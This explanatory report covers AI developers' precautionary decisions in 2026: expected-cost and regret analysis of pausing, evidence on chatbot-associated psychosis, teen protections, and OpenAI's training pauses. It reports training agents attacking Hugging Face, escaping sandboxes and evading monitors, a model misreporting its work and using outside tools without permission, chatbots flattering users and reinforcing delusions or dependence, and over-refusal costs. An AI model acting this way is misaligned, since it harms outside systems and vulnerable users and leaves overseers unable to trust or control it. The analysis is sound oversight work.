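The trial still makes it much less likely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the central tasks, and both figures were far too high. But a developer could not have known this in May 2025, when experts' expectations supported caution. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after the release of Opus 4, when developers had already moved on to newer models.

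### A worked example

An invented example shows how a developer could make this kind of decision more openly. Suppose staff notice an unfamiliar behaviour during training and think there is a 10% chance that it reflects a real danger. Continuing would cause 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the company uses, if the danger is real and none if it isn't. Pausing would cause 5 units of harm either way.

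If a danger has a 10% chance of being real and continuing would then cost 100, the expected cost of continuing is 10, so pausing at a cost of 5 is better. But suppose the developer can also run a test that costs 1 and always gives the right answer. Testing first and pausing only if the danger is real has an expected cost of 1.5, which is 1 for the test plus 10% of the 5 for pausing.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one misses 30% of real dangers, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100) = 4.35. Testing is still better than pausing at once, but only slightly. If the test also raises a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases, the expected loss rises to 5.25, and the developer should pause without testing.

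If the developer has no idea whether 10% is right, it can use minimax regret, a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities. For each option, the developer works out the regret in each possible case, which is how much more it would pay than if it had known the truth and chosen the cheapest response. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost at 10% | Largest regret |
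|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 10 | 95 |
| Pause | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect test, then pause if needed | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Test that misses 30% of real dangers | 34.5 on average | 1 | 4.35 | 29.5 |

With a perfect test, expected loss and minimax regret both favour testing first. With the flawed test, testing first still has the lower expected loss, but pausing has the smaller maximum regret, at 5. Under minimax regret, the developer should rely on the test only if it misses fewer than about 4% of real dangers, and few evaluations of new failure modes could be shown to meet that standard.

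Minimax regret suits a developer that can't estimate the probability of harm at all, but it gives a far-fetched danger the same weight as a likely one. The rule would favour pausing even if the chance of harm were one in a million. A developer using it also needs something like OpenAI's plausibility criterion to decide which dangers to consider.

A developer can also combine pausing and testing, which the example treats as separate choices. In August 2026 OpenAI paused the less secure work on Astra and kept testing it. A developer can also apply protections without pausing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. If extra protections cost 2 and prevent 90% of the harm, their expected cost at a 10% chance of danger is 3, which is lower than that of a full pause.

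### Objections to acting early

The 10% and the 100 in the example are made up, but the developer often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. In the example, pausing is better than continuing whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Staff who disagree about whether it is 8% or 40% can still agree to pause. If their estimates range from 1% to 20%, the disagreement affects the decision, and a better test is worth running.

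This reply is weaker for extreme harms. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, pausing would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were above 0.05%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% one. The developer then has to rely more on whether anyone can describe a believable route from the model to the harm.

Acting early also disadvantages people who would have used the model safely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. While other defenders waited for access, any flaws Astra would have found for them stayed open to attackers.

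ChatGPT agent's protections had similar drawbacks. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the second-stage biological monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share could well be higher in ordinary use, because attempts to make a weapon are much rarer there than among the test examples.

The calculation should include these losses. If the loss from pausing were 15 instead of 5, continuing would be better than pausing at a 10% chance of danger, though a perfect test would be better than either, with an expected loss of 2.5. These losses are also a reason to keep precautions narrow and to give vetted researchers wider access, as OpenAI planned to do for biology. Protection doesn't always make a model less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing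 fewer harmless ones.

Some critics suspect that companies announce dangers partly for publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound impressive. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety worker at OpenAI, made this criticism when Anthropic withheld a model from the public. She noted that the company had provided no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. In her view, withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for independent experts to check its claims. Henry Ajder, quoted in the same article as Khlaaf, thought the claims were substantial and did not think the decision was for show.

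A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, calls OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent a significant step. But that approval doesn't verify the evidence for the precaution or show that OpenAI carried it out. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the same launch, says OpenAI's standard for protecting High models from theft is so vague that outsiders basically can't disprove a claim to have met it. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason to demand test results and independent access, but not to leave the protections off.

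Finally, a pause may achieve little if a rival releases a similar model anyway. If the rival's model would still cause part of the harm in the example, then at a 10% chance of danger, pausing is worthwhile only when it prevents more than half of the harm. A company that expects its rivals to catch up within weeks could reasonably decide that a long pause would not prevent that much.

Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far one careless company can weaken the safeguards of others, although OpenAI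 decides for itself whether it has met them.

The argument about rivals is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another company's model. It is a much weaker excuse for a developer whose own model might break out of a test or damage someone else's systems. If OpenAI's agents attack an outside company during training, that company is harmed just as much even if a competitor was taking the same risk.

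## How are mitigations built for harms to users that medicine has not yet defined?

Developers find it harder to name a harm that develops in a user's mind over weeks of conversation than the danger of a model helping with biological weapons or hacking. Since 2025, doctors, families and journalists have described chatbot users who developed delusions (fixed false beliefs), became manic, reached a suicidal crisis, or grew so attached to a chatbot that they neglected other people. Many call the delusional cases "AI psychosis" (psychosis is a loss of contact with reality), but medicine doesn't recognise this as a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has established that chatbots cause the illness.

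OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in October 2025 without waiting for doctors to settle the question.

### What the evidence supports

The most detailed evidence comes from individual patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. A substance had set off his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had a cold and total insomnia for a week before she reached hospital with a slight fever, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively. The replies were bad in both cases, but either patient might have fallen ill without a chatbot.

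Medical records give some idea of how often psychosis is linked to chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. Of the 28 patients, 24 came in after the May 2024 release of GPT‑4o, an OpenAI model later known for flattering users. That fits the idea that flattery did damage, but more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

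The true number could be higher, because the count would miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. The same problem affects a Danish study of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, which PsyPost describes as linking ChatGPT use to worse symptoms.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Ong, 2026) analyses 19 chat logs from users or relatives who reported psychological harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The logs are good evidence of how such conversations unfold, but they can't show how often they happen, since people volunteered them because something had gone wrong. A British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners has a similar bias, because therapists are less likely to meet people who felt better after talking to a chatbot. In that poll, 80% worried about clients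 relying too much on AI and 76% thought it was harming clients' wellbeing (Clarke, *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice*).

Heavy chatbot use can be a cause of psychosis or an early symptom of it, and the two are hard to tell apart. Someone in the first weeks of psychosis often sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and looks for an explanation of strange experiences, and a chatbot will discuss them at any hour. In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, which is consistent with either explanation.

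Randomised trials can show whether something about chatbot use causes harm, but only if researchers can assign it. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as text or voice, for four weeks. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants largely decided for themselves how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Researchers also couldn't run a trial that tried to make people delusional, because no ethics committee would approve it.

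Most experiments test the chatbot without involving patients. Psychiatrists tested three versions of ChatGPT with prompts that a person with psychosis might write. They found that every version responded badly at a rate that would be unacceptable in medicine, according to Psychiatric News. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* adds that GPT-5 did better than the free product most people use. Researchers in California plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated records could show whether symptoms began before the conversations changed.

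In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts. If they are right, most users were never at risk, but a company could still reduce the harm by changing the chatbot.

### How OpenAI defined a poor response

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out a five-step method. The company lists the kinds of harm, starts to measure them, asks outside experts to review its definitions, changes the model and the product, and measures again. It records its definitions in guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the signs of trouble in a conversation and how the model should and shouldn't respond.

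In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT should acknowledge that he is frightened, tell him clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggest people he could talk to. To decide that ChatGPT shouldn't confirm the belief, OpenAI didn't have to determine whether such a user has psychosis, mania or severe anxiety. A developer can therefore build a mitigation for a condition that has no agreed definition, although somebody still has to judge which responses are good.

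More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing model answers, advising on the approach and rating responses. Although they have far more training than any automated grader, OpenAI found that they agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so on that assumption the clinicians' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

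The table gives OpenAI's main estimates. The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT‑4o, and the other columns compare it with the GPT-5 of August 2025.

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Fall in poor responses, judged by clinicians | Acceptable responses in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
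| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The weekly rates show the scale of these problems among users. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts 0.07% of users at about 560,000 people a week. The rates don't estimate the harm ChatGPT causes, because people also have these problems without using it.

The automated tests show the biggest gains but are the weakest evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a new model with just as many faults in different places would have scored better. Other AI models also graded the tests. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, though their comparison used a different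 baseline and different conversations.

### Better responses and better outcomes

All of these figures measure what ChatGPT writes, not what happens to the user afterwards. A user may ignore a helpline number or take the same question to another chatbot. To show better outcomes, OpenAI would have to find out whether, for instance, fewer users ended up in hospital or more of them talked to a friend or a doctor. City AM asked in October 2025 how often the new responses prevent harm, and OpenAI's later figures don't show that either.

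OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it didn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) reported figures that are easier to interpret. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

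Independent tests partly support the company. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users and found newer models far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested several models in a 116-turn conversation about the belief that reality is a simulation. 404 Media reports that GPT‑4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better.

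*DelusionEval* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It had different models write the next reply in 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. Newer models, larger models and models that reason before answering did not consistently do better. The histories often contained pages of encouragement from an earlier chatbot, which the new model had to break with. That may be harder than responding to a simulated user, and it is closer to the situation that matters most. But 18 people are too few to represent everyone at risk.

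Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays designed by clinicians, in which six models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. Transluce found that some models urged a distressed user to seek support and helped write a farewell note in the same reply, which a test that only counted helpline numbers would have passed.

Most of these tests use simulated users, and Stamatis and Hull (2026) point out that nobody knows how closely the tests resemble real use. They examined more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, the company behind the study, so the study's favourable comparisons need independent checking, but the criticism of simulated tests is fair.

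### When most alerts are wrong

A company that wants to do more than improve its replies has to decide which users are in trouble. Suppose a detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of affected users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, then among a million users:

- 700 are affected, and the detector flags 693 of them;
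- 999,300 are not, and the detector wrongly flags 9,993 of them;
- of the 10,686 alerts, 693 are right, which is about 6.5%.

There are about 14 false alarms for every correct alert. Specificity would have to be about 99.93% for half the alerts to be correct. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

The problem also affects the 0.07% estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the same figure even if nobody were ill.

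A company's reasonable response to an alert depends on how much harm the response would do if the alert were false. If ChatGPT becomes a little more careful or mentions a helpline, a healthy user loses very little, so 6.5% may be good enough. It is nowhere near good enough for calling the police or telling a parent that their child may be psychotic. False alarms also accumulate over time. If each weekly check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 41% of healthy users would receive at least one in a year.

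A second check reduces false alerts. Suppose a reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the detector's, confirms 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 1,120 alerts remain, and just over half are correct. However, 76 of the 700 affected people now go without help, compared with 7 when the detector is used alone. ChatGPT could also ask the user a question before doing anything more.

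The base rate matters much less after an explicit disclosure. If half of the people who write that they have a plan to kill themselves mean it, 99% of the same detector's alerts about them would be correct. Explicit statements can therefore justify stronger action than a vague pattern of gloomy messages.

Deployed systems can be too sensitive in some cases and not sensitive enough in others. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that crisis alerts in OpenAI's health service sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in some higher-risk ones. Changing the alert threshold would reduce one error but increase the other, so fixing both requires a detector that is better at telling the cases apart.

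### Protections for minors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Other changes to ChatGPT between the two rounds of testing could explain some of the differences in the results, and the group didn't measure how much its raters agreed.

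Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts needed a referral to some source of help. Responses to these prompts included one 77% of the time before the launch and 74% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Responses naming a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%, while those involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that needed none. Follow-up questions had almost disappeared. Such questions can keep a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, but clinicians also use them to find out whether someone is in immediate danger.

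To test parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, but some had been linked for longer. In weeks of wider testing, the testers received four alerts and concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. If so, OpenAI may be waiting for repeated signs to reduce false alarms. That would be a sensible response to the base-rate problem when the signs are ambiguous, but not when a teenager's first disclosure is explicit.

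A correct alert can also put a teenager in danger if it goes only to an abusive parent. The testers invented one teenage girl who lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him.

OpenAI also predicts users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the time of day, then moves suspected minors to the protected version. For seven days, testers posed as younger teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age of 13 but never applied the protections. Longer use might have triggered the switch, but a plain statement of age should be easier to act on than a prediction. Parental controls have a similar gap. Consumer Reports notes that a child can open another account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

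Limits on minors' chats vary in strength. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. A ban removes the risk on that service if the company knows its users' ages, but some teenagers may go to another service. OpenAI chose a narrower limit, under which ChatGPT refuses romantic role play and shouldn't encourage dependence. In the tests, ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. Dependence was harder to prevent. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

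OpenAI promised more frequent break reminders for teenagers. Testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts and saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions spread across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat when they should depend on time spent. The testers didn't check whether a reminder persuades anyone to stop.

### Privacy, autonomy and acting early

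Better detection usually requires a company to know more about its users. A safety summary may catch a danger that no single conversation reveals, but ChatGPT then keeps a note about someone's worst moments. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Adults whom age prediction wrongly classifies as minors also have to verify their age through an outside company.

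Adults may also object to a company deciding what is good for them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would be sent to models that reason before answering. Some users reacted strongly when ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of a chat. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't ask might never know. Telling everyone when a switch happens would be easy and would meet part of the objection.

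Restricting chatbots too much can also harm users. Clarke cites a survey of 2,000 children aged 11 to 17, 43% of whom had used AI for advice or emotional support. Some of them may have nobody else to ask, and a chatbot that answers every sad message with a helpline number could teach them to stop mentioning how they feel.

Acting early is easiest to defend when the measure is mild. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language built up substantially less when a chatbot adapted its replies to signs of it in the user's messages. A company can adapt replies this way without telling a parent, closing an account or giving anyone a diagnosis.

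The evidence supports a fast response to explicit statements of suicidal intent, with a way to reach another trusted adult when home is unsafe. It doesn't yet justify alerting parents to faint warning signs or barring all teenagers from open-ended chat. Companies could learn more by introducing these uncertain measures as trials. For example, OpenAI could randomly assign consenting families to two versions of the alerts and ask parents and teenagers some months later whether an alert had led to help, to an argument, or to the teenager using a different chatbot.

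## How are decisions revised when the evidence changes?

A trial of parental alerts would help only if OpenAI were willing to change the alerts in response to the results. AI developers often change course. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had been about to release, and Anthropic rewrote the policy that had committed it to pausing. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a company changed a decision because it learned something or because a rule became inconvenient.

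### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Policy analysts have worked on this problem in other fields. Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, describes adaptive planning, a method he first outlined in 2001 with Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how much each would matter. A new failure in an AI model often fits that description. Planners could prepare for the worst case, but Walker points out that this is expensive and may still fail if the surprise is of another kind. He recommends acting now and preparing to change:

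1. State the goal and what would count as success.
2. Choose a basic plan and write down the conditions it needs in order to work.
3. Look for ways the plan could fail, and guard against them from the start.
4. Choose signposts, which are the facts to monitor, and give each one a trigger, the level at which someone must act.
5. Prepare the response to each trigger before it is needed, including any engineering work or money.

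Most responses keep the plan on course. If the plan can no longer reach its goal, or the goal has changed, the planners start again. Planners have used versions of this method for flood protection in the Thames Estuary and water management in New York.

A developer whose agent fills in web forms could also use this approach. Suppose the basic plan lets the agent send statements to public authorities if a person approves each one. The plan could fail if people approve statements without reading them, so staff check a sample of 1,000 approved statements every month. If more than two are false, staff switch off these submissions the same day, using a control they have already tested. If staff find no false statements in 30,000 checks, they drop the approval step for routine forms such as parking permits. By the rule of three, the error rate would then be below about 1 in 10,000. Setting a trigger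 for relaxing the rule keeps the approval step from becoming permanent just because nobody reviews it.

Setting the trigger in advance leaves the developer less to decide under commercial pressure. Without a plan like this, the developer would wait for a false police tip and then decide what to do while customers were asking for the feature back. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes a similar pressure in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). AI companies all say they want to build the technology the right way, but she asks whether the public can trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

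The method has a mixed record. Decision Research's *Learning and Adaptive Management* concerns a related practice in which agencies run policies as monitored experiments. It calls this a wonderful idea that has rarely succeeded, partly because inflexible institutions hinder learning. Flood planners also know to measure water levels, whereas an AI developer may not know what to measure until something has gone wrong. General triggers can help, since a rule that any unauthorised access to an outside system stops the run works without anyone predicting how the access will happen. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts is similar. The alert is the signpost, and 30 minutes without an explanation triggers a pause.

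### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, to give itself time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, it cited the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely as a response to the attack.

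Astra's hacking ability fell under an existing trigger, the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. But the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and an attack that has already happened is a different kind of evidence. Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, before OpenAI assessed Astra on 7 August, so the attack probably caused the pause, and the assessment added further restrictions.

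The pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned RL runs stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but didn't specify how much. *Path to Astra*, the company's later account, reports that the run began on 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* took the measures as a sign that containing models during development was starting to require substantial computing power, infrastructure and time.

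On 20 September another model in training reached the internet without authorisation. Kahn notes that this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since announcing its August measures, and takes it as evidence that those measures were insufficient. He adds that the research group Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, so the company's report may not have covered everything.

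This time OpenAI published terms for restarting. It would confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls and carry out more red-teaming. That was an improvement on August, but OpenAI didn't commit to any particular red-teaming result. This matters when a company can repeat a test. Suppose a system that is still unsafe has a 20% chance of passing each round by luck. If the rounds are independent and the company can keep testing until the system passes, there is a 67% chance that it will have passed by the fifth round. Fixing the number of rounds beforehand, or publishing all the results, would guard against this.

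OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to the company, agents it had set to attack its own systems found several ways out of their isolated environments, and it repaired the weaknesses before restarting. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, or ones that a monitor would notice but staff might be slow to close.

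The bad results seem to have affected what OpenAI did, because it made the repairs before resuming training. But outsiders learned about them only on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, hadn't verified the company's fixes.

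Some critics object to the assumption behind both pauses. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks OpenAI's default position is that RL must go ahead and the company will try to minimise incidents. Heelan would instead let a company run RL only if it could guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. OpenAI didn't include a guarantee like Heelan's in its terms for restarting, or state there how much risk to outsiders it considered acceptable.

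### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, in an article thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the pause. The pause was about keeping models contained, while the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its own behaviour, which a better-sealed test environment would not have fixed. Some coverage confused the two decisions, and WBOI's presenter described the pause as applying to GPT-6.1 Astra.

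Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Her explanation, as reported, included no scores.

After the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, OpenAI decided that problems such as deception could block a launch even when users liked a model, and that rule fitted this case. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a reasonable way to apply the rule, and the comparison could have favoured the new model.

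Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. thezvi welcomed it but was unhappy that it had been necessary, and thought OpenAI was releasing models too fast (GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old). Toner also called it a good decision, but stressed that there is no settled science of safe development and that companies are "kind of improvising as they go".

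If Altman is right, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a harder case, because few companies would want to ship a product that ignores its customers' wishes and misreports its own work. A better test of the rule would be a model that was much more useful than its predecessor but slightly more deceptive. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also didn't waste all the work, because OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with RL and build later models from it.

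### Persuasion and the pledge to pause

Companies have also relaxed or removed commitments. Persuasion was one of four risks in OpenAI's first framework in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and planned to address it instead through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

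OpenAI's general reason was that the framework should cover only risks that met its five criteria. It didn't say in the announcement which of them persuasion failed. The most likely are the requirements that a risk be measurable and that its harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, because persuasion's effects are hard to isolate and usually build gradually. OpenAI cited no finding that its models had become less persuasive or that persuasion was less dangerous than it had thought.

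Collman and colleagues objected when Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments, and their objection also applies to OpenAI. The European Union's code of practice, published three months later, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit that code and California's law. Regulation has therefore partly restored coverage of a risk that OpenAI removed from its own list, without any announcement that the evidence had changed.

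Anthropic's revision went further. Version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that one company's pause prevents little harm if its rivals carry on.

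An earlier version contained a milder form of this idea, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, approves of the clause for being conditional and open, but objects that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm. The same objection applies to the new condition. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so each could decide that it needn't pause.

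The new policy relies more on published plans. Anthropic now has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls "subject to change", though it promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. It records changes in a public log. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted staff to work on more basic security improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. Another entry records its announcement on 5 May that it wouldn't set a new goal on data retention, a decision it had promised to announce by about 10 May.

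These entries are useful because they show the old goal, the new one and the reason for the change. But they mostly concern the company's schedule, and it's harder to find out what happens if the protections aren't ready. The roadmap does include a clear trigger for biological and chemical weapons. If Anthropic determines that a model could significantly help expert-backed teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, it will extend its existing protections to more uses. Anthropic also considers it plausible that AI systems will automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it only "expects" to have met most of its goals by then.

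Anthropic was still willing to pause after dropping the pledge, as its training delay in November 2026 showed. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy alone.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI also considers its framework out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Under the first version, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if its risk after protections was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI keep developing a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and the company's leaders decide.

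OpenAI promised that the next version of its Preparedness Framework would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, and would involve outside organisations. In late September it published its guidelines for reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express reported that the framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

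In the meantime, OpenAI has changed its procedures. On 18 November it described the safety reviews that a model now needs to move from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. OpenAI attributed the change partly to the Hugging Face incident, from which it learned not to depend on isolation alone.

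The reviews are fixed points at which new evidence could stop a model, so they are closer to adaptive planning than either pause. But OpenAI hasn't published what result would fail a model, and it says only that its judgements "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group. The company's current rules are spread across the 2025 framework and several later posts, and outsiders can't easily tell which parts are commitments and which describe current practice.

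### Three questions for any revision

One way to judge these decisions is to ask whether the company stated the trigger beforehand, whether the evidence is public, and whether opposite evidence would have reversed the decision.

| Decision | Trigger stated beforehand? | Evidence public? | Would opposite evidence have reversed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | For Astra's hacking ability, but not for the attack | Mostly, after the pause had ended | Unclear, because OpenAI set no result for restarting |
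| OpenAI's second pause | For stopping one run, but not all training | The incident within days, the test results three weeks after the restart | Probably, as OpenAI made repairs before restarting |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | In general terms, since 2025 | The reasons, without scores | Probably, as OpenAI compared it with its predecessor |
| OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews | No | The reasons, but no pass mark | Unclear |
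| Removing persuasion | No | The criteria, but not how persuasion measured up | Unclear |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Partly, in the earlier clause about rivals | Rivals' releases, but not how Anthropic judges its lead | Possibly, if Anthropic gained a significant lead |

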